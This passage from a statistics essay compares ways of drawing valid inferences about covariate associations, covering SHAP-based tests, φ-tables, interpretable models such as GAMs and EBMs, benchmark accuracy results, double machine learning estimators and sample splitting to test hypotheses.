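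In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) pick the covariates with the largest mean absolute SHAP values and regress the model's predictions on them. The resulting table reports coefficients, standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values, like that of an ordinary regression. But this regression does not use the observed outcomes, and the standard errors only measure how well a straight line fits the model's predictions.

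As an extreme example, suppose a covariate has no association with the outcome, and a linear regression estimates its coefficient as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.1. If the φ-table includes all the covariates, it reproduces this linear model perfectly. The coefficient is still positive, but its standard error is zero, so a reader who took the p-value to be about the outcome would be certain of an association that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues say that their coefficients describe the trained model, not the process that generated the data, and that their intervals don't account for the selection of covariates by SHAP.

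The table is useful for its original purpose of separating importance from direction in a fitted model. Kim and colleagues prove that the two can differ completely. If the model is $x_1^2+x_2$ with independent standard normal covariates, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, but the best straight line through the predictions has zero slope in $x_1$ because the effect of $x_1$ is U-shaped and symmetric about zero.

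### Which hypothesis does each method test?

The last column of this table shows whether each method, given a large sample and a good model, would find an effect for a noisy copy that adds nothing once the original covariate is known.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Detects a noisy copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared or absolute SHAP (Whitehouse and colleagues) | The covariate's true marginal SHAP value is zero for everyone | No |
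| Pointwise interval (Miftachov and colleagues) | Its true conditional SHAP value is zero for patients with these covariate values | Yes |
| Whole-curve test (Morzywołek and colleagues) | Its conditional Shapley value for the treatment effect is zero for practically everyone | Yes, if the original predicts the effect |
| Shapley values of accuracy (Williamson and Feng) | It never improves the best possible prediction, whatever else is known | Yes |
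| Refitting without the covariate | The two fitted models are equally accurate | No |
| Conditional predictive impact | Redrawing the covariate, given the others, does not increase the error | No |
| Shapley regression (Joseph) | What the model learned about it does not help explain new outcomes | No |
| φ-table (Kim and colleagues) | The best straight line through the model's predictions is flat in this covariate | Only if the fitted model uses the copy |

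Conditional predictive impact is therefore the clearest test for a researcher who wants to know whether a covariate has a conditional association with the outcome. The methods marked "yes" in the last column can also detect unconditional associations, so a significant result from them doesn't show which kind of association is present.

### LIME

None of these methods provides an interval for LIME, and it is unclear whether anyone has proved a comparable result for it. Garreau and von Luxburg's mathematical analysis of LIME treats the classifier as fixed, as does BayesLIME.

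The problem looks solvable in principle. For a given case and fixed settings, a LIME coefficient is a weighted average of the classifier's predictions at artificial points. Replacing the predictions with the true risks gives a target that depends only on the population and the settings. This target contains no square or absolute value, so one correction based on the prediction errors for real patients should remove the first-order bias. As with SHAP, the correction would work only if there are real patients wherever LIME places its artificial points.

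LIME's usual settings would cause further problems. Its lasso step keeps only a few covariates, so a small change in the classifier can make a coefficient jump to zero, and the normal approximation then fails. A narrow kernel also leaves few real patients near the case, which would make the interval very wide.

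## When does an interpretable model or a direct estimator do better?

Getting a valid interval from SHAP is complicated, and a researcher can estimate an association more simply in two ways. The first is to fit an interpretable model and read the association from it, which works well if the model's form is close to the truth. The second is to choose one association in advance and estimate only that. This direct estimator needs fewer assumptions about the form of the relationship, but the researcher must already know which association to ask about.

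### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining flexible models. An explanation that reproduced a model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. An interpretable model avoids these errors because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

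Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still predicted them after adjustment for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, race predicted the scores in ProPublica's model only because a linear form fitted them badly.

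The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME does near one case, and weaker against summaries. For example, the average difference in predicted risk between two groups isn't wrong just because it leaves out most of the model. Rudin suggests calling most explanations "summaries of predictions". A researcher who wants to know about one covariate needs only one correct summary, not a copy of the whole model.

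An interpretable model also meets only the first of the three conditions for reading an explanation as an association. Its explanation describes the model correctly, but the model may not match the regression function. The COMPAS example also shows that readability doesn't guarantee this match, since ProPublica's linear model was readable.

Others have replied to Rudin on different grounds. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that such models need explaining too. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that many real problems are too complicated for interpretable models, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average. That view concerns predictions for patients, whereas in a study of risk factors, a less accurate model may be better if it gets the relevant association right.

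### A straight line through a U-shape

A simple example shows how a readable model can get an association wrong. Suppose a hospital divides 900 patients into three equal groups by body temperature:

| Temperature | Patients | Deaths | True log odds | Log odds in a logistic regression with a linear term | SHAP value in a perfect flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 60 | −1.39 | −1.73 | 0.52 |
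| Normal | 300 | 15 | −2.94 | −1.73 | −1.04 |
| High | 300 | 60 | −1.39 | −1.73 | 0.52 |

The odds of death are 4.75 times as high outside the normal temperature range as inside it, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 8.3. The difference between the SHAP values, 1.56, gives the same odds ratio. A regression with temperature coded as −1, 0 and 1 misses this association because the best straight line is flat. Its odds ratio is 1.0, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 1.25 and a p-value of 1, so a reader of the regression table would wrongly conclude that temperature has little to do with death.

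Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, simulated a similar failure. Their covariate was spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the outcome was 1 if the covariate, plus a little noise, was between −6 and −2.5 or between 0 and 1.5. A random forest was right 94.8% of the time and logistic regression 74.8%. The regression did about as well as always predicting 0, which would be right about 75% of the time because the two ranges cover a quarter of the scale.

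In another of their simulations, the true log odds were linear, and logistic regression did better than the forest (90.7% against 74.6%). Even the true model would average only about 84% there, so the test set was probably small, but we would expect logistic regression to do better in this case.

A squared term for temperature would solve the problem in the table, but the researcher has to think of it, and of every other curve and interaction that might matter.

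### What each model reports

A generalised additive model (GAM) models the log odds as a sum of flexible curves, where a logistic regression would use straight lines. The software estimates each curve from the data, with a penalty for wiggliness. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) has the same additive form but builds each curve from many small trees, going through the covariates in turn and adding a tree for one covariate at a time. It can then add interactions between selected pairs. A small decision tree uses a few yes-or-no questions and gives a predicted risk for each combination of answers, called a leaf.

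| Model | What it reports about a covariate | Interval or test | Main way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One conditional odds ratio per unit | Standard interval and p-value | Curves or interactions that the researcher left out |
| GAM | A curve of log odds | Approximate band around the curve, and a test of whether it is flat | Interactions |
| EBM | A stepped curve, plus a heat map for each selected pair | Bootstrap band, often too narrow | Interactions among three or more covariates, or pairs it did not select |
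| Small tree | The thresholds at which it splits, and the risk in each leaf | None as standard | Smooth relations, and covariates that it had no room for |

If an EBM includes an interaction, its single-covariate curves don't fully describe the associations. In the earlier model, with log odds of $-2+x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, the true log odds ratio for $x_1$ is 1 when $x_2=0$ and 3 when $x_2=1$. If the EBM puts as much as it can into the single curves, the step for $x_1$ is 2, an odds ratio of 7.4 that is true of no patient. Adding the values from the interaction's heat map recovers 1 and 3. Unlike a SHAP plot, the EBM displays everything needed for this calculation, but the reader has to do it.

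A tree can drop an important covariate because another one carries similar information. It also picks its thresholds to separate the outcomes in the training data, so an ordinary confidence interval for the risk in a leaf is valid only if it is computed from new patients' data.

The usual bands for EBMs come from bootstrap refitting, and Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, found that they can be far too narrow. In simulations with 1,000 cases and a continuous outcome, they measured how often 95% intervals for the whole model contained the truth:

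| Covariates | Bootstrap: coverage | Bootstrap: width | New method: coverage | New method: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 0.39 | 95% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.55 | 95% | 3.07 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.80 | 95% | 3.90 |

An interpretable model therefore doesn't guarantee a valid interval. The new method averages the trees instead of summing them, which makes the fitted curves converge to a limit with a known distribution. Averaging also shrinks the curves, so one version rescales them afterwards and another changes the fitting to avoid the shrinkage. The second version, used in the table, allows correlated covariates as long as no two produce nearly the same curves.

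However, the intervals are five to seven times as wide, and the new model had larger prediction errors than the ordinary EBM in every row. The theory also assumes that the true relationship is additive, with noise of constant variance. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as readmission or death, to future work, so researchers can't yet use these intervals for them.

### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

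Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in accuracy on a fixed dataset, and interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example with loan defaults in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.801, boosted trees 0.789 and a neural network 0.792, and AUC varied by almost 0.03 between test folds. A decision tree with seven leaves matched the boosted trees' accuracy of about 72%. They argue that noisy outcomes let many different models predict about equally well, and that some of these are likely to be simple.

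A large health survey gave similar results. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8405, an EBM and XGBoost each had 0.8430, and CatBoost, another kind of boosted trees, had 0.8439. TabICL, a tabular foundation model, scored highest, at 0.8440. Tabular foundation models learn from a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones, and then predict outcomes in a new table without further training.

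The choice of covariates affected AUC much more than the choice of model. Two of the original covariates, a chest CT scan and a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, could be consequences of the heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst models.

Across many datasets, however, flexible models do have an advantage. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, a rating from chess. By the usual formula, a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on ten datasets for every one it loses. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report recent results for the benchmark's 38 classification datasets:

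| Method | Elo | Average error reduction if the best method for each dataset replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 20% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 19% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 19% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4% |

EBMs perform almost as well as boosted trees. The Elo gap implies that an EBM should beat LightGBM on about a third of datasets, and the last column suggests that it usually loses by little. All the methods except LimiX-2 are averages of several tuned models, which makes the EBMs harder to interpret. The linear model is much further behind. The best foundation models now lead everything else by a wide margin, and LimiX-2 should beat LightGBM on about 95% of datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), another foundation model, TabPFN-3, had a higher AUC than CatBoost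 on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

No interpretable model is clearly best for yes-or-no outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable models on 79 datasets. EBMs did slightly better than the rest and naive Bayes did clearly worse, but the order of the others depended on the dataset.

In a study of associations, these comparisons are mainly useful for checking the form of the model. If a flexible model predicts much better than a logistic regression on the same covariates, the regression is probably missing a curve or an interaction. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) similarly recommends keeping an interpretable model as a benchmark when its accuracy is comparable. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the regression's odds ratios are right. A U-shaped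 relation for one covariate among 37, as in the heart-attack survey, might change the AUC by less than 0.001.

### Problems that interpretable models share

Many of the problems described earlier come from the data, so a readable model has them too.

Suppressors get large coefficients in a logistic regression too, and a GAM or EBM would draw a steep curve for one.

Correlated covariates are just as hard to separate with an interpretable model. In the earlier example, the outcome was $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, and the covariates had a correlation of 0.99. A linear regression on 100 cases would typically give each coefficient an interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, although both true values are 1. These wide intervals show the uncertainty, whereas a SHAP ranking from one boosted model might put either covariate first without any warning. But if the researcher uses a lasso or a small tree, the model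 may drop one covariate and give no interval for it.

Equally accurate readable models can also disagree. Rudin and colleagues measured how much the prediction error grew when they scrambled a covariate of the loan data:

| Model | Outside credit score | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
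| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The last two models are both interpretable and had almost the same AUC. But a researcher would report that the share of revolving credit matters most if they used the logistic regression, and that it doesn't matter if they used the additive model.

Leaving out a covariate can make the associations estimated by any model misleading. Suppose smoking raises an outcome by 10 units, coffee has no association with the outcome once smoking is known, and the share of smokers is 30 percentage points higher among coffee drinkers. A linear regression without smoking then gives coffee a coefficient of 10 × 0.3 = 3 units. This coefficient correctly describes the data without the smoking variable, but the association between coffee and the outcome is zero when smoking is held fixed.

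Finally, the standard interval assumes that the researcher chose the covariates before looking at the outcomes. A researcher who screens 20 irrelevant covariates and then uses the same patients to fit a logistic regression with those that pass can easily find convincing associations that are due to chance.

### Estimating the association directly

A direct estimator starts from the association, for example between heart failure and readmission among patients who are alike in all other covariates. Let $D$ be 1 for patients with heart failure and 0 for others, let $X$ be the other covariates, and let $Y$ be readmission. The researcher might want the average difference in risk,

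$$E\bigl[P(Y=1\mid D=1,X)-P(Y=1\mid D=0,X)\bigr],$$

or an adjusted log odds ratio.

*Risk estimation using probability machines* estimates such quantities with a random forest. The researcher predicts every patient's risk twice, once with heart failure and once without, and averages the differences. In simulations where a logistic model was correct, the forest's estimates were nearly as precise as that model's. The method is simpler than SHAP, and its result has a clear meaning. But it is a plug-in estimate, so if the forest shrinks the association, the average difference will be too small.

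A direct estimator can avoid most of this bias by using flexible models only to adjust for the other covariates. The standard example is the partially linear model,

$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ can have any shape and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every combination of $D$ and $X$. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\theta$ is a difference in risk. Let $\ell(X)$ be the average outcome given $X$ alone, and $m(X)$ the share of patients with $D=1$ given $X$. Averaging the model over $D$ gives $\ell(X)=\theta\,m(X)+g(X)$, and subtracting this from the model leaves

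$$Y-\ell(X)=\theta\,\bigl(D-m(X)\bigr)+\varepsilon.$$

The unknown function $g$ has dropped out. What remains is a regression of the unpredictable part of readmission on the unpredictable part of heart failure. The estimate $\hat\theta$ solves

$$\sum_i\bigl(D_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\Bigl\{Y_i-\hat\ell(X_i)-\theta\,\bigl(D_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\Bigr\}=0.$$

In practice, the researcher does the following:

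1. Divide the patients at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train one flexible model to predict readmission and another to predict heart failure, both from $X$ alone.
3. For each patient in the part set aside, subtract the two predictions from the actual values.
4. Repeat this for the other parts, then solve the equation for $\theta$ with all the patients.

The standard error is $\sqrt{\sum\hat v_i^2\hat e_i^2}\big/\sum\hat v_i^2$, where $\hat v_i=D_i-\hat m(X_i)$ and $\hat e_i$ is the expression in curly brackets evaluated at $\hat\theta$. The method is called double machine learning because it trains two models.

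The estimate above is much less sensitive to errors in the models than a plug-in estimate because its bias depends on products of errors. Suppose half of all patients have $D=1$, the true difference in risk is 10 percentage points, and $m(X)$ has a standard deviation of 0.22. A plug-in estimate that subtracts an estimate of $g$ from $Y$ and regresses the result on $D$ can have a bias of up to 4.5 points if the typical error in the estimate of $g$ is 0.05. If $\hat\ell$ and $\hat m$ both have errors of 0.05, the bias of the estimate above is at most 1.4 points. Halving the errors reduces these limits to 2.2 and 0.3 points.

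The errors of the two models must still shrink faster than about $n^{-1/4}$, as for the SHAP intervals. But only those two models need to be accurate, and there are no density ratios to estimate. Tabular foundation models are also a good choice here, because only their accuracy matters and nobody has to explain them.

If the difference in risk varies between patients, $\theta$ is an average that gives more weight to those whose $D$ is hard to predict. Suppose two groups are equally large. In one, half the patients have heart failure and the difference in risk is 4 points. In the other, a tenth have it and the difference is 20 points. The plain average is 12 points, but $\theta$ is 8.2. A researcher who wants the plain average can use another estimating equation, which corrects the two predicted risks with the prediction errors of patients who do and don't have heart failure. The resulting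 estimate becomes unstable if some kinds of patient almost always, or almost never, have heart failure.

### An adjusted odds ratio

For a log odds ratio, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid D,X)}{P(Y=0\mid D,X)}=\theta D+g(X),$$

and the corresponding equation is

$$\sum_i\Bigl\{Y_ie^{-\theta D_i}-(1-Y_i)e^{\hat g(X_i)}\Bigr\}\bigl(D_i-\hat m_0(X_i)\bigr)=0,$$

where $m_0(X)$ is the share of patients with $D=1$ among those who were not readmitted. The hip-surgery data from the first section are a simple check. With no other covariates, $m_0$ is 42/689, because 42 of the 689 patients who stayed out of hospital had heart failure. The second term in the curly brackets then sums to zero, and the equation becomes

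$$7e^{-\theta}\times\frac{647}{689}=24\times\frac{42}{689}.$$

Its solution is $e^\theta=4.5$, the odds ratio in the two-way table. With more covariates, the flexible models adjust for them, and $e^\theta$ remains a conditional odds ratio.

With direct estimation, the researcher still has to choose which covariates to adjust for and which comparison to make. If the researcher adjusts for a collider, the estimate will include collider bias, and its confidence interval will be valid only for the biased quantity. Direct estimation can also miss the association of a continuous covariate, as logistic regression can, because the term $\theta D$ is a straight line. In the body temperature example above, $\theta$ would be zero, and the researcher would have to know in advance to compare patients outside the normal range with those inside it.

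### Explore on one half, test on the other

SHAP can help with this choice. A researcher can use it to look for a hypothesis in one part of the data and then test that hypothesis in the other:

1. Split the patients at random and put one half away.
2. In the first half, fit flexible models, look at SHAP plots, and compare several models and seeds.
3. Write down the hypothesis: the covariate and its coding, the covariates to adjust for, the estimand and the test.
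4. Run that analysis once on the second half, and report the result whatever it is.

With the temperature data, a SHAP plot from 450 patients would probably show the dip in the middle, suggesting the hypothesis that the odds of death are higher outside the normal range. In the other 450 patients, the odds ratio would again be about 4.75, with an interval of roughly 2.2 to 10.4. That interval is valid even though the researcher found the hypothesis by looking at plots, because the second half of the data wasn't used to find it. SHAP doesn't have to meet any of the three conditions here. If its plot is misleading, the hypothesis will probably fail the test.

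Levy and O'Malley automated part of this approach. Their software fits a random forest, ranks pairs of covariates by their SHAP interaction values, and adds the products of the top pairs to a logistic regression. They tried it on genetic data in which the effect of one gene depends on another. On test data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.47, no better than chance. The forest reached 0.80, and the logistic regression with the added interactions reached 0.85. A lasso that could choose from all possible pairs reached only 0.77. On diabetes data, logistic regression and the forest both had an AUC of 0.83, and adding interactions to the regression did not change its AUC.

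The gains were smaller elsewhere. On 277 public datasets, the forest's average AUC was 0.077 higher than that of plain logistic regression. Based on the line Levy and O'Malley fitted to the results, adding interactions would recover only about 0.01 of this on a typical dataset. Much of the rest may be due to curved relations, which they did not add to the regression. The regression with interactions roughly matched the forest on 37 datasets, but they picked these because the method had worked unusually well on them.

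They found the interactions in the training data and measured the AUC on other cases, so the improvement in the genetic example is real. They also report odds ratios for the new interaction terms, but don't say whether they estimated these on the same training data. If they did, the intervals are probably too narrow and the odds ratios too far from 1. Estimating the final regression on a separate half of the data would solve this.

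Splitting the data reduces statistical power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an association using all its patients has only about a 51% chance using half of them. The hip-surgery study had 31 readmissions, so each half would have about 15, too few for either a flexible classifier or a regression with several covariates. For a study of that size, it is better to use the SHAP plot to generate hypotheses and test them on new patients.
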